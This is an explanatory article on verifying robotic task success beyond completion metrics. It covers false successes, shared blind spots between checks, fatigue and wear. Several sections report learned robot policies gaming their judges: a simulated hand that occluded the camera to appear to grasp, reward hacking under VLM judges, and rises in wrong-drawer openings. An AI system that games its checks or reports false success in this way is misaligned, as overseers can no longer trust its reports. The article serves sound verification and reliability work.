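# Verifying that a robotic task succeeded in substance, not just by its completion metric

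## What a robot's completion signal reports and what it leaves out

Robots that handle objects in factories, warehouses and homes use a completion signal to decide and report that a task is over. The signal may be a measurement, a rule or a statement, and it usually covers something narrow, such as whether the arm has travelled a set distance, the gripper has closed, or a model given a camera image has output "yes". The true outcome is the state of the work, the surroundings and the robot after the task, whatever the robot reported. Verifying the task means finding out enough about that outcome to decide whether to believe the signal, and whether the success involved damage or other side effects that the signal leaves out.

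A recurring example will be a robot arm that pushes an electrical connector into a plastic housing. The housing has thin metal pins inside and a plastic latch at its edge, which bends as the connector passes and snaps back over it once the connector is fully inserted. The controller reports success when the connector reaches a set depth, say 8 mm. It calculates that depth from the angles of the arm's joints, so it measures how far the gripper has moved, and the programmer has assumed that the connector moved with it.

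### How a robot comes to report success

The 8 mm rule is a sensor threshold, and research on insertion has used many like it. *OmniTact* (2020), which introduced a touch sensor, counted an electrical plug as inserted when its prongs were in the outlet and less than 2 mm remained between the two surfaces. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks* (2019), the robot earned a reward of 1 when an insertion signal appeared and 0 otherwise. The flexible gripper in *High-speed electrical connector assembly by structured compliance in a finray-effect gripper* (2023) has even less information, because it searches for the socket along a programmed path without force feedback. The end of such a scripted motion is the completion signal unless an engineer adds a test afterwards.

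In a simulator, a program can read the exact position of every object, so researchers write a goal test, which is code that returns success or failure. The test can still be wrong even when the positions are exact. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the goal tests of 142 simulated tasks and found 61 defects, of which 40 let incomplete work pass and 21 rejected work that met the instruction. One task asked the robot to place an object on a stand. The test required the object to be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and the gripper to have received the command to open. It passed a robot that was still holding a computer mouse 21 cm above the stand, because it checked only the command and not whether the fingers had opened.

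Such defects change published scores. Song and colleagues repaired the tests and rescored released policies, the programs or trained models that choose a robot's actions. Several were vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The repairs changed the verdict on up to 9.1% of a policy's rollouts, or recorded attempts. A threshold in the wrong place can also distort scores, even without a coding error. *SPECOLA* (2026) describes a task with two mugs in which one model's score rose from 90% to 100% once the near misses counted as successes.

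On a physical robot, no program can look up an object's position, so a learned model often judges whether the task succeeded. *PAKT* (2026) trains one image classifier for each assembly task, including inserting a memory module, and reports success whenever the classifier's score on the wrist-camera images exceeds 0.85. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, is a more general judge.

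A robot's control system can also report whether its own task succeeded. *FORGE* (2024) trained a policy to predict its own success, and on a snap-fit buckle the prediction was right in 27 of 29 runs. Both errors were missed successes, which are less serious than false reports of success. In *Contact Harness*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the VLM GPT-6 Astra control of an arm and had the model report when it had finished. They scored the insertions separately, counting one as successful only if the connector had reached its mechanical limit in the socket, even if it looked seated on camera. By that standard, 136 of 150 attempts succeeded across 15 types of connector.

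Even reaching a mechanical limit only shows how deep the part went, though, so someone has to decide what else "inserted" requires. *PACE* (2026), which tested robots on keys and several kinds of plug, counted a run as a failure if the part came loose after insertion or if excessive force at the wrist triggered a safety stop. The connector in the plastic housing should count as inserted only if its latch is also closed.

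Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and sorted them by the source of the verdict: a person, a written rule, a trained model, or the robot's own model. They found that the easiest and quickest verdicts to obtain also give the weakest evidence about the task. A person can judge whether the robot achieved the task's purpose, but slowly. A model's confidence in its own actions takes almost no effort to obtain, but it describes the model rather than the result of the task.

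### Five outcomes behind the same report

Suppose the arm reports "depth reached" at the end of each of five runs. In one run, the connector is seated, the latch has closed, the pins are straight and nothing is damaged, so the report matches the true outcome.

In another run, the latch has not closed, and vibration will eventually work the connector loose. This is a false success, a task reported complete although the robot did not achieve its goal. The connector may have slipped in the gripper, or sprung back after the arm let go. *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (Choi, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes the second problem in a machine that inserts six metal terminals at once. The terminals were unstable in the housing until the final lock, and the rebound from the push could drive the whole set backwards, so the machine clamps the cable during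 the last stage.

Pushing harder is the obvious remedy, but it can bend a pin as the connector latches. In a damaging success like this, the robot achieves the goal but harms the work, the surroundings or itself. Whether a run counts as a damaging success or a false success depends on how the factory defined the goal. If the goal is a closed latch, the bent pin is damage, but if the goal is a working circuit and the pin misses its contact, the run failed. *A Coordinated Dual-Arm Framework for Delicate Snap-Fit Assemblies* (Kumar, S and colleagues, 2025) describes how resistance drops suddenly when a snap-fit gives way, which can make the arm overshoot. The harm may therefore come just after the robot achieves the goal.

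The connector in the fourth run has latched with straight pins, but its housing has a fine crack. It carries current today and fails some months later. This is latent damage, which exists when the task ends but shows only later or under a different test. The force reading may give no warning of it. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Documented Strengths to Force Limits*, studied pegs that are slightly larger than their holes. Such a peg keeps pressing outwards after it is aligned. The outward forces on opposite sides largely cancel, so the sensor at the support registers little while the material stays under stress. The study used aerated concrete and brick, and its stresses came from computer models, so only the mechanical principle carries over to a plastic housing. That principle shows that a limit on pushing force cannot by itself rule out a crack.

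In the last run, the connector is perfect and the rubber on the gripper's fingers is slightly thinner than before. Nothing is broken, but the robot has used some of its margin, the distance between the current condition and the point at which the work or the robot fails. One run uses a trivial amount, and a later section gives the formulas for how these amounts add up.

### Three questions for whoever checks the work

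A person checking these runs can ask whether the robot reached the goal, what else changed, and what the workpiece and the robot can still do. Asking whether the robot reached the goal reveals the unlatched connector. Asking what else changed reveals the bent pin, which the first question misses. The crack and the worn gripper are also changes, but an inspector who sees them may not know whether they matter, because that depends on how much load the housing can take and how many more grips the rubber will last.

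Most of the completion signals above cover only the goal, but some recent simulation work also records other changes. *OopsieVerse* (2026) gives the robot and every object a health value that starts at 100 and falls with mechanical, thermal or fluid damage, and it keeps this value separate from task success. *LEASH* (2026) sorts each run into harm, safe success or safe incomplete, and a run that causes harm counts as harm even if it finishes the task. The share of all runs that are safe successes, meaning they reach the goal without recorded damage or rule violation, is a safe completion rate. Damage that nobody looked for does not lower this rate.

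Checking whether the finished work still functions usually takes a physical test. For connectors, *Compliant finray-effect gripper for high-speed robotic assembly of electrical components* (2023) mentions pushing, pulling and pushing the cable again after mating. Pulling on the cable reveals an open latch immediately, but it would probably not reveal a small crack, and a hard enough pull could make one worse.

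### What each sensing channel can reveal

Robots and the people who inspect their work have a few sources of information. Joint sensing, or proprioception, measures a robot's joint positions, velocities and motor currents. The other sources are cameras, force and touch sensors, microphones and scales. These provide roughly the following information about the connector.

| True outcome | Joint sensing | Cameras | Force and touch | Sound | Weight |
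|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seated and sound | Jump in velocity at the snap | Closed latch, if in view | Brief surge at the snap; holds under a pull | Click | No change |
| Not latched | No jump | Gap or raised latch, if in view | Comes loose under a pull | No click | No change |
| Bent pin | Perhaps extra resistance | Hidden once the connector is in | Extra or sideways force during the push | Little | No change |
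| Cracked housing | Little | Only a crack on a visible surface | Perhaps a sudden drop in force | Perhaps a crack at the time | No change |
| Worn gripper | Slow drift over many runs | Close view of the fingers | More slipping, changed grip pressure | Little from worn rubber | Too small to notice |

Latching is the best-studied case. Kumar and colleagues recorded about 500 snap-fit insertions with several sensors and trained the same small network on each sensor's data. The networks using joint velocity and force along the push each detected 84% of the snaps, while those using touch pads and contact microphones detected about 63%. All of these results were inflated because the researchers cut the data so that each snap fell inside a window. On a live stream, the same networks performed inconsistently. A purpose-built network that used only joint velocity reached 98% on recorded data, but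 Kumar and colleagues warn that high friction or gearing in the arm can hide the jump in velocity when the part snaps in.

Force readings need interpretation. The plugs in *PACE* included Ethernet plugs, which have a springy latch and need a sustained push. With these plugs, a rise in force can mean either normal progress or harmful jamming. Shan and colleagues note that the force estimate at their robot's wrist gives the size and direction of a load but doesn't determine where the contact is. A camera can help locate the contact, but it cannot measure how hard the parts press on each other.

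Sound can also be used to check the robot rather than the connector. *WaveVerif* (2025) uses the noise of motors and joints, which varies with speed and direction, to test whether a robot moved as it was supposed to. A tablet left nearby can record this noise. Weight checks wouldn't help with any of the five runs here, but they would reveal a missing part or an empty box.

None of the channels covers every row, and all of them detect the bent pin and the crack poorly while the connector is in place. An inspector may have to unplug the connector, apply a load, or take an X-ray. Using a different sensor also doesn't guarantee an independent check, which is a test of the true outcome whose errors have different causes from those of the completion signal. The next section discusses independence.

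### Counting a check's errors

A check can accept a bad outcome or reject a good one, and a single accuracy figure combines both errors. The miss rate is the share of bad outcomes the check accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of good outcomes it rejects. Balanced accuracy averages accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.50.

In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026), two simulated arms had to insert a peg, and Bedi kept only the runs that the robot had flagged as successes. One check used joint velocities, and the other used the position and size of the object in the final camera image. Neither check used the simulator's own record, which showed which flags were false. The published rates for the 150 test runs correspond to these counts; the last row is added for comparison.

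| Check | Good runs accepted | Good runs rejected | Bad runs accepted | Bad runs rejected | Miss rate | False rejection rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint velocities | 83 | 19 | 17 | 31 | 35% | 19% | 0.73 |
| Camera image | 101 | 1 | 3 | 45 | 6% | 1% | 0.96 |
| Accept every run | 102 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |

Of the 150 runs, 102 were good, so accepting every run is right 68% of the time but catches none of the 48 bad ones. The joint check is right 76% of the time, only 8 percentage points more, but it removed 31 of the bad runs. Even so, 17 of the 100 runs it accepted were bad.

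Bedi treats the joint figures as an upper limit because they depend on tiny velocity differences in a noiseless simulator that a real sensor would lose. The failures were also fairly easy to see on camera, because the failed pegs were not seated near the socket. A connector at full depth with an open latch would be harder to see.

### When reported successes become training data or rewards

When a report on one connector is wrong, the loss is limited to that connector or one product. The harm grows when engineers use the reports to train the next policy. In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy recorded runs, so a false success enters the training set as an example of good work. Bedi's robot flag was wrong in 159 of 500 insertion runs, nearly a third, but Bedi had deliberately disturbed the objects to produce failures.

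Using the signal as a reward is riskier than using it as a filter. Wan and colleagues argue that a filter's errors tend to average out over a large collection of runs, whereas training pushes a policy toward whatever scores well, including cases the judge gets wrong. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured this with a robot told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Training against a learned visual judge raised the robot's success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, which the success rate alone would not show. On a physical arm, the wrong-drawer rate rose from 8.3% to 24.2%, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's true record of completion.

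The connector task can have the same problem. If the reward is given at 8 mm, a run that bends a pin gets the same reward as one that doesn't, so training does not favor a gentler push. In *EvoHIL* (2026), a success classifier can trigger a reward, but a run becomes a positive example for retraining the classifier only when a person explicitly confirms it. This addresses part of the problem, but the person still needs a way to see whether the pin is bent.

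## Why a check needs evidence the completion signal did not use

Factory staff who don't trust a robot's completion signal can add a second check. The check helps less if it is wrong about the same connectors as the signal. If both rely on a camera that the robot's arm is blocking, the second check adds very little.

### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose a robot reports 1,000 tasks complete, and 50 of them are false successes. A check catches 90% of the false successes that its evidence can reveal. It also wrongly rejects 2% of the 950 real successes, or 19 tasks.

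If the check's errors are independent of the signal's, it catches 45 of the 50 false successes. The factory then accepts 936 tasks, of which 5 are bad (0.5%). If instead 30 of the 50 come from a cause that hides the failure from both the signal and the check, such as a blocked camera they share, the check misses those 30 and catches 18 of the other 20. The factory then accepts 963 tasks, of which 32 are bad (3.3%).

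| | No check | Check with independent errors | Check that shares the cause of 30 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| False successes caught | 0 | 45 | 18 |
| False successes accepted | 50 | 5 | 32 |
| Good tasks rejected | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Tasks accepted | 1,000 | 936 | 963 |
| Share of accepted tasks that are bad | 5.0% | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| Miss rate of the check | 100% | 10% | 64% |

If a fraction s of the false successes comes from the shared cause, and the check misses a fraction m of the rest, its overall miss rate is s + (1 − s)m. Here that is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. Improving the same kind of check barely helps, because raising its catch rate on the rest from 90% to 99% removes only about 2 of the 32 bad tasks it misses. Moving the camera so that the shared cause hides 15 failures instead of 30 removes 13 or 14 of them.

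Independence in this sense concerns only bad connectors. The signal and the check are dependent if the check is more likely to accept a bad connector when the signal has accepted it. Their results will also match for most good connectors, but that is because both results are correct.

An engineer can easily overlook a shared cause when testing the check. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated arm that had to put a cube in a tray. A VLM judged success from the last image of a low camera in front of the tray. The VLM accepted no failures in the first set of test images from this camera, but whenever the arm in those images was still holding the cube over the tray, the cube was above the rim and the gap beneath it was clearly visible. Guan and colleagues then ran 40 scenes with the cube held both above and below the rim. The VLM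 accepted none of the 160 failures above the rim and 148 of the 160 below it, where the rim hides the gap.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers call a shared cause of this kind a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can defeat redundancy. They trace the first guidance on modelling these failures to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety.

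The simplest model uses one number, β, for the share of a unit's failures that come from a cause affecting every unit at once. If each of two backup units fails with probability q, the chance that both fail is roughly βq + ((1 − β)q)². With q at 1% and no common cause, both fail once in 10,000 demands. With β at 10%, both fail about 11 times in 10,000. The common cause matters more as the units become more reliable. At a q of 0.1%, the same β makes a double failure about 100 times more likely than if the failures were independent.

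The safety standard IEC 61508 suggests this model, but the model fits a robot's checks only loosely. It assumes that the units are alike and that a common cause disables all of them, whereas more detailed models also allow a cause to disable only some. The signal and the check in the 1,000-task example are not alike, since the occluded camera accounts for 60% of the signal's false successes but 94% of the check's misses (30 of 32).

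Estimating β also requires records of units failing together, which are scarce for software. One component may share different causes of failure with different components. A wrist camera might share its calibration with the depth reading and its lighting with a second camera, so no single β would describe it.

### Programs written apart that failed together

Separate equipment can still produce the same errors, because its designers may make the same mistakes. The best-known test of this comes from N-version programming, in which several programmers write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

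In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further test cases. A program failed a case if any of its 241 results differed from those of a heavily tested reference program or if it raised an error.

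Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had already been cleared of ambiguities through earlier use. Using programmers from two universities did not prevent shared faults either, since every fault that programs had in common appeared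 at both.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the method, and several former students objected that the programming had been casual and the testing inadequate. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed to a later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which also found that failures were not independent. That experiment used a development process close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics took part. The remaining objection, which Knight and Leveson raised themselves, is that their own programs were small and the result may not carry over to other software.

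Voting still made failures about 17 times rarer. The average program failed on 0.07% of cases, and a vote among three failed on 0.004%. If the three programs had failed independently, the vote would by calculation have failed on roughly 0.0001% of cases, so the shared mistakes removed most of the benefit that independence would have brought. A later section covers majority votes among models that judge robots.

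The finding has become relevant again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out, language models have lowered the cost of writing extra versions of a program. If one model writes both the robot's goal test and the program that checks it, both may contain the same mistake, as the students' programs did. For the connector, both could test the depth but not the latch.

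### Degrees of independence

A check can therefore be more or less independent of the completion signal. It can differ from the signal in several ways, each of which removes some shared errors but leaves others.

| What differs | Example for the connector | Shared error this can remove | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A camera on the other side of the housing | The arm blocks one view | Neither camera can see the pins |
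| Physical quantity | A pull on the cable instead of a depth reading | The connector slipped in the gripper | A cracked housing holds during the pull |
| Model or training set | A judge trained on other recordings | One model learned a bad shortcut | Both models receive the same blocked image |
| Moment | A second look after the arm lets go | The connector springs back on release | A crack grows months later |
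| Party | The customer's inspector unplugs a sample | The supplier gains from reporting success | Both work from a drawing that omits the latch |

Even a second view from the same kind of sensor can help a lot. In another experiment, Guan and colleagues let a VLM choose which attempts would train the next version of a simple policy, and measured the final success rate from the simulator's own record. They tested eight combinations of VLM, task and camera. In the weakest combination, the final policy succeeded in 75.6% of attempts. This rose to 94.0% when training attempts also had to pass on a second view. Across all eight, the policies trained with a second view finished between 93.8% and 97.4%, although in one combination the second view brought no gain.

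Using a different model on the same images may achieve less. In the drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues, two reward models scored attempts that opened the wrong drawer about as high as successes. Robometer, a published model for scoring robot videos, gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61. RoboReward-8B, another such model, gave both 0.95. A factory that used one model as the completion signal and the other as the check would gain little protection against opening the wrong drawer.

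Models may also share errors from their training labels. Wan and colleagues describe how human verdicts on robot behaviour become training data for automatic judges. Two judges trained on the same verdicts can repeat the same human mistakes. A judge can also pick up an error from the robot's own account of what it did. A later section covers experiments with judges that start without that account.

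Independence between parties has the most formal definition. The engineering association IEEE (2025) publishes IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation whose current edition dates from August 2025. *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, a Malaysian government guide, cites the 2012 edition for the rule that an independent verifier needs technical, managerial and financial independence. NASA's *SWE-141*, a software requirement with guidance, defines all three. Technical independence means the verifiers did not help develop the system. Managerial independence means they have a separate chain of command and decide what to analyse, how and when. Financial independence means the developer does not control their budget.

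In the connector example, the people who wrote the 8 mm rule would not design the check, the production manager would not choose which connectors the inspector unplugs, and the inspector's budget would not shrink when production fell behind. These three rules address pressure and habits of thought, but they don't ensure that the evidence differs from what the completion signal used. An outside inspector who reviews the same blocked camera image could satisfy all three rules and still miss the 30 false successes.

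In an annex to the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005) recommended comparing reused software with a newly built prototype, and wrote that two independent sources should be unlikely to make similar errors. Knight and Leveson's results are a reason to measure how often independent sources make similar errors.

### What training does to a check

The calculation so far assumes that the shared cause accounts for a fixed 30 of 50 failures. If the check supplies the reward, training can change that number by making behaviour that fools the check more common. Even if the check was independent of the robot's completion signal when the engineers installed it, the policy has since adapted to the check's errors.

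In an early example from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on human preferences. People compared pairs of short clips, and a model trained to predict their choices supplied the reward. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place itself between the object and the camera, which made it look to the people watching as if it were grasping the object.

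Learned judges have since replaced people in many such experiments, and researchers have measured the same effect. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from random behaviour on 40 tasks, using only a model's estimate of progress as the reward. The robots succeeded at least 50% of the time on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, and on 5 tasks with Gemini. Most of the failures with these judges were reward hacking, in which estimated progress was high but true success was low. The judges missed brief events, misread partly hidden objects, and gave credit when an object was only close to its goal.

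Newer models are now available, so the exact counts are dated. The pattern also appears in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), where a VLM provided the reward for a simulated robot learning to assemble a nut. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

Luo and colleagues explain why such errors can grow even while the policy improves. They use a standard result for training that rewards a policy but penalises it for moving far from its original behaviour. At the optimum, the new frequency of each behaviour is proportional to

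old frequency × e^(score / T),

where a larger T holds the policy closer to where it began. If training is gentle, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score is above the average of all attempts. It does not have to score higher than a real success.

In the drawer task, 17% of the original policy's attempts succeeded, 14% opened the wrong drawer and the remaining 69% failed in other ways. The average score was 0.32 over all attempts and 0.61 for wrong drawers, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. With an illustrative T = 0.5, and every attempt assigned its group's average score, the formula gives 30% successes and 23% wrong drawers. The policies that Luo and colleagues trained ended at about 27% and 25%. Both outcomes became more common, while the lower-scoring failures became less common.

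The usual test of a reward model would not have revealed this. Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time, close to guessing, when the failure involved the wrong drawer. The overall figure was high because the many other failures were easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues therefore propose a test to run before training. An engineer runs the original policy a few hundred times, labels the outcomes, and compares the average score of the wrong-object attempts with that of the attempts they could replace. The test's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, the test predicted a problem, and the rate of stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, it predicted no problem, and the wrong stacks disappeared.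 The test requires someone to have thought of wrong objects as a category, so it does not protect against kinds of failure that nobody has identified.

A check can also lose sensitivity when nobody trains against it. Guan and colleagues trained a policy for the tray task using only successes that the simulator had confirmed, so the VLM's judgments did not affect training. Success rose to 97.0%, compared with 66.8% for an untrained policy. Attempts in which the VLM accepted a cube that the arm was still holding over the tray fell from 5.0% of all attempts to 0.9%. But the VLM missed 50.0% of failures of this type, compared with 31.1% for the untrained policy, because the cube was below the rim in a larger share of the remaining failures.

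The factory in this situation would receive fewer bad parts, but it could no longer assume the old miss rate. The size of the effect may be particular to this experiment, because the policy was a simple script with adjustable settings, and the height for releasing the cube also set the height for holding it. Refitting the script to all its attempts, good and bad, was enough to raise the miss rate to 41.4%. In both this experiment and the drawer task, though, engineers learned of the problem only because the simulator kept a record that neither the policy nor the judge used.

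### When a better completion signal is the better choice

Improving the completion signal is sometimes a better use of money than adding an independent check. In the 1,000-task example, suppose engineers move the blocked camera so that the signal detects the 30 hidden failures. The robot then reports 970 tasks complete, of which 20, or 2.1%, are bad. That is lower than the 3.3% left by the original signal followed by a check that shares its blind spot, and no good work is rejected. If the independent check is then added and catches 90% of the 20, 2 bad tasks remain among 933 accepted, or 0.2%.

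Experiments also support improving the signal. Luo and colleagues repaired the drawer reward by resetting, in simulation, every object the instruction did not name, then showing the new images to the same Robometer model. The wrong drawer now looked untouched, so opening it earned no credit. On the physical robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original reward.

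Schroeder and colleagues built a better judge, SOLE-R1, and trained it on both expert and flawed attempts. Robots trained on its scores reached at least 50% success on 24 of the 40 tasks, and it usually detected their failures. Removing the flawed attempts from its training data made reward hacking more common again.

Requiring a higher score from the original camera view can provide much of the benefit of adding a second view. In five of the eight combinations that Guan and colleagues tested, the stricter threshold gave final success rates about as high as the second view did, or higher. But it was riskier. In one combination, it rejected so many good attempts that final success fell from 91.4% to 72.8%, while the second view gave 93.8%.

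These repairs all depend on knowing what is wrong. Engineers could move the camera or reset the drawers because they had learned from some other record which failures the signal was counting as successes. An independent check on a sample of the work can provide that record, even if it is too slow to run on every task. A later section covers the cost and frequency of such inspections.

A check can rarely be fully independent of the completion signal. Both usually depend on the same definition of success, and often on the same calibration or lighting. NASA requires independent verification of software only for certain projects, such as human spaceflight and missions costing more than $1 billion, and a maker of connectors can seldom afford an equivalent. But the three-program vote shows that partial independence can still remove most failures, so a factory can start by changing whatever is most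 likely to make the signal and the check wrong at the same time.

It is much harder to prove that the remaining shared errors are rare. Suppose an engineer collects 300 failed tasks that the signal accepted as successes, and the check catches every one. At the 95% confidence level, the check's true miss rate on such failures could still be as high as 1%. If 5% of reported completions are false, finding those 300 would mean examining about 6,000 reported completions with a test more reliable than either the signal or the check. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for systems that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

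## How successful runs use up tolerance and service life

The equipment that inserts the connectors may be close to failure even if the completion signal and an independent check are both right about every connector. Each insertion bends or rubs something, usually far too little to change that run's result, so a pass/fail record stays perfect until the accumulated damage crosses a limit. The Space Shuttle's O-ring seals, which a later section covers, eroded on flights that returned safely.

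In *Prolonging Tool Life*, Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025) had a physical robot arm push a 2 kg cylinder to a target or open a door with 3D-printed plastic tools until the tools broke. They tested two tools on each task, with policies trained only to finish the task. The tools broke after averages of 281, 522, 611 and 844 successful runs. The researchers had put small notches in the tools to make them break sooner, so tools without notches should last longer.

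When a tool weakens with use, a long series of successes is weak evidence that the next run will succeed. The earlier calculation, in which about 300 clean results put an error rate below 1%, doesn't apply here because it assumes that every run has the same chance of failing, and a weakening tool becomes more likely to fail.

The success rate also did not distinguish gentle policies from harsh ones. In simulated door opening, a policy trained to spare the tool and a policy trained only to open the door both succeeded every time. Under the gentle policy, one tool's estimated life was 4.6 times as long and the other's was 6.5 times as long. On the physical arm, the gentle policy raised one tool's average life from 522 runs to 824. The other tool lasted 611 runs under the door-only policy and was still intact after 1,900 under the gentle one.

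### Adding up fatigue

Those tools broke from fatigue, the damage that repeated loads cause even when each is too small to break the part. The standard way to add it up is the Palmgren–Miner rule. According to Inspectioneering's *FFS Forum* (2023), Palmgren published a version for ball bearings in 1924, and Milton Miner's 1945 paper made the method popular. Miner, in *Cumulative Damage in Fatigue*, treated each load cycle as using up a fixed percentage of the part's life, and tested the idea on an aluminium alloy. In symbols,

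D = Σ nᵢ / Nᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of cycles the part has had at load i, and Nᵢ is the number that would break a new part at that load alone. The rule predicts failure when D reaches 1.

Suppose the robot's gripper contains a metal spring that flexes once at each insertion. At the normal load it would last 100,000 cycles. When a connector jams slightly and the arm pushes harder, the load is one that the spring could survive only 5,000 times. After 20,000 normal insertions and 3,000 overloads,

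D = 20,000/100,000 + 3,000/5,000 = 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

The robot has reported 23,000 successes, and all the connectors may be sound. The spring has enough life left for 20,000 normal insertions or 1,000 overloads. The overloads made up 13% of the runs but caused 75% of the damage, so the number of completed runs is a poor measure of the spring's condition.

An overload need not be much harder than a normal push to shorten service life considerably. Wu and colleagues calculate N from Basquin's law, in which life is proportional to stress^(−b) and b depends on the material. If b is 10, a 35% increase in stress shortens life by a factor of 20.

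Force at the robot's wrist doesn't give the stress inside a part, though. Wu and colleagues also trained a policy to minimise the torque at the end of the arm, and it did poorly on one of the four simulated tools because it pushed with a weak part of the tool. Their own method simulates the stress in each small piece of the tool, adds up the damage to each piece separately, and takes the tool's life to be that of the piece that would fail first. If one run causes damage D to that piece, a new tool can survive 1/D − 1 further runs of the same kind. The physical tools broke close to where the simulation gave the shortest life, but the robot could not do this calculation while working because it could not measure the stress inside the tool.

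### Where the fatigue sum goes wrong

The rule gives the same total whatever order the loads come in, but real parts don't behave that way. Manson and Halford, in *Re-examination of Cumulative Fatigue Damage Analysis*, explain that when high loads come before low ones, parts usually fail before the sum reaches 1. When low loads come first, parts usually last beyond it. For two loads in succession, they predict failure when

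(n₁/N₁)^a + n₂/N₂ = 1, with a = (N₁/N₂)^0.4.

If the gripper's spring took all 3,000 overloads first, this formula predicts that it would break after about 14,300 of the example's 20,000 normal insertions, when the simple sum is only 0.74. If the normal insertions came first, the spring would survive all 23,000 runs and could take about 1,980 more overloads instead of 1,000.

A working robot would experience the two loads in a mixed order. Manson and Halford calculate a case in which a part repeatedly receives a block of high loads and then a block of low ones, with each block using 1% of the part's life at that load. The Palmgren–Miner rule predicts failure after 50 repetitions, while their more detailed rule predicts it after about 26.

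Tests have produced larger errors. Hectors and De Waele (2021), in *Cumulative Damage and Life Prediction Models for High-Cycle Fatigue of Metals*, report that the rule often overestimated life by a factor of 10 or more under random loads. They add that it leaves out damage from loads below the fatigue limit, the level that some metals can supposedly withstand forever.

Engineers still use the rule because it is simple. It appears in leading design standards for steel structures, and Gear Technology's *Nonlinear Analysis of Gear Fatigue Damage under Variable Load* describes the linear approach as the most widely used. The spring's D is useful for comparing gentle and harsh ways of doing the task, but with a tenfold error, the spring could break at a D of 0.1. A factory that relies on the sum to schedule replacements needs to test some springs under the loads its robot actually applies.

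### Wear from rubbing

Surfaces that slide against each other lose material, and the usual first estimate is Archard's wear law:

Q = K W L / H

Q is the volume of material worn away, W is the force pressing the surfaces together, L is the total sliding distance, and H is the hardness of the softer surface. K is a unitless number that engineers find by experiment. It depends on the materials and the surface finish, and typical values range from about 10⁻⁸ for mild wear to 10⁻² for severe wear. Doubling the force or the distance doubles the wear if K stays the same.

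Suppose the fixture that holds the plastic housing has a metal slide, which moves 10 mm under a force of 20 N at each insertion. With a wear coefficient K of 10⁻⁵ and a hardness of 1,000 N/mm², the slide loses 0.000002 mm³ per run, or 0.2 mm³ after 100,000 runs. If the wear is spread evenly over 5 mm², the surface is then 0.04 mm lower, an average loss of 0.4 nanometres per run.

No inspection of a single run would detect 0.4 nanometres of wear. The prediction also depends on an accurate K, which can change by orders of magnitude if wear goes from mild to severe, and new surfaces often wear at a different rate until they have run in. Measuring the slide every few thousand runs is therefore safer than relying on the formula. A later section covers measured wear on working robots.

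### How small errors use up a tolerance

A worn slide matters because the connector has to line up with the housing. Suppose the insertion works as long as the two are within 0.10 mm of each other sideways. The robot contributes an error of up to 0.03 mm, the fixture 0.02 mm and variation between parts 0.05 mm. If these errors are independent, engineers usually combine them by root-sum-square, because all three are unlikely to be at their largest in the same direction at once:

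√(0.03² + 0.02² + 0.05²) = 0.062 mm

That leaves a margin of 0.038 mm. When wear raises the fixture's share to 0.06 mm, the total becomes

√(0.03² + 0.06² + 0.05²) = 0.084 mm

and the margin is 0.016 mm. The robot still completes its insertions, but more than half of the margin has gone.

The remaining margin will also go faster. The first 0.04 mm of extra fixture error used up 0.022 mm of margin, but only another 0.021 mm would use up the last 0.016 mm. While the fixture's error was small, variation between parts made up most of the total error, so most of the wear did not show up in it.

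Root-sum-square can be too optimistic. If all three errors reached their maximum in the same direction, they would total 0.10 mm with a new fixture, leaving no margin, and 0.14 mm with the worn one. The method also treats wear as extra play, which moves the housing a little in either direction. A slide that wears on one side may instead move every housing the same way. A constant shift of 0.04 mm adds directly to the original 0.062 mm, for a total of 0.102 mm, which is over the limit.

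### Measuring the distance to the limit

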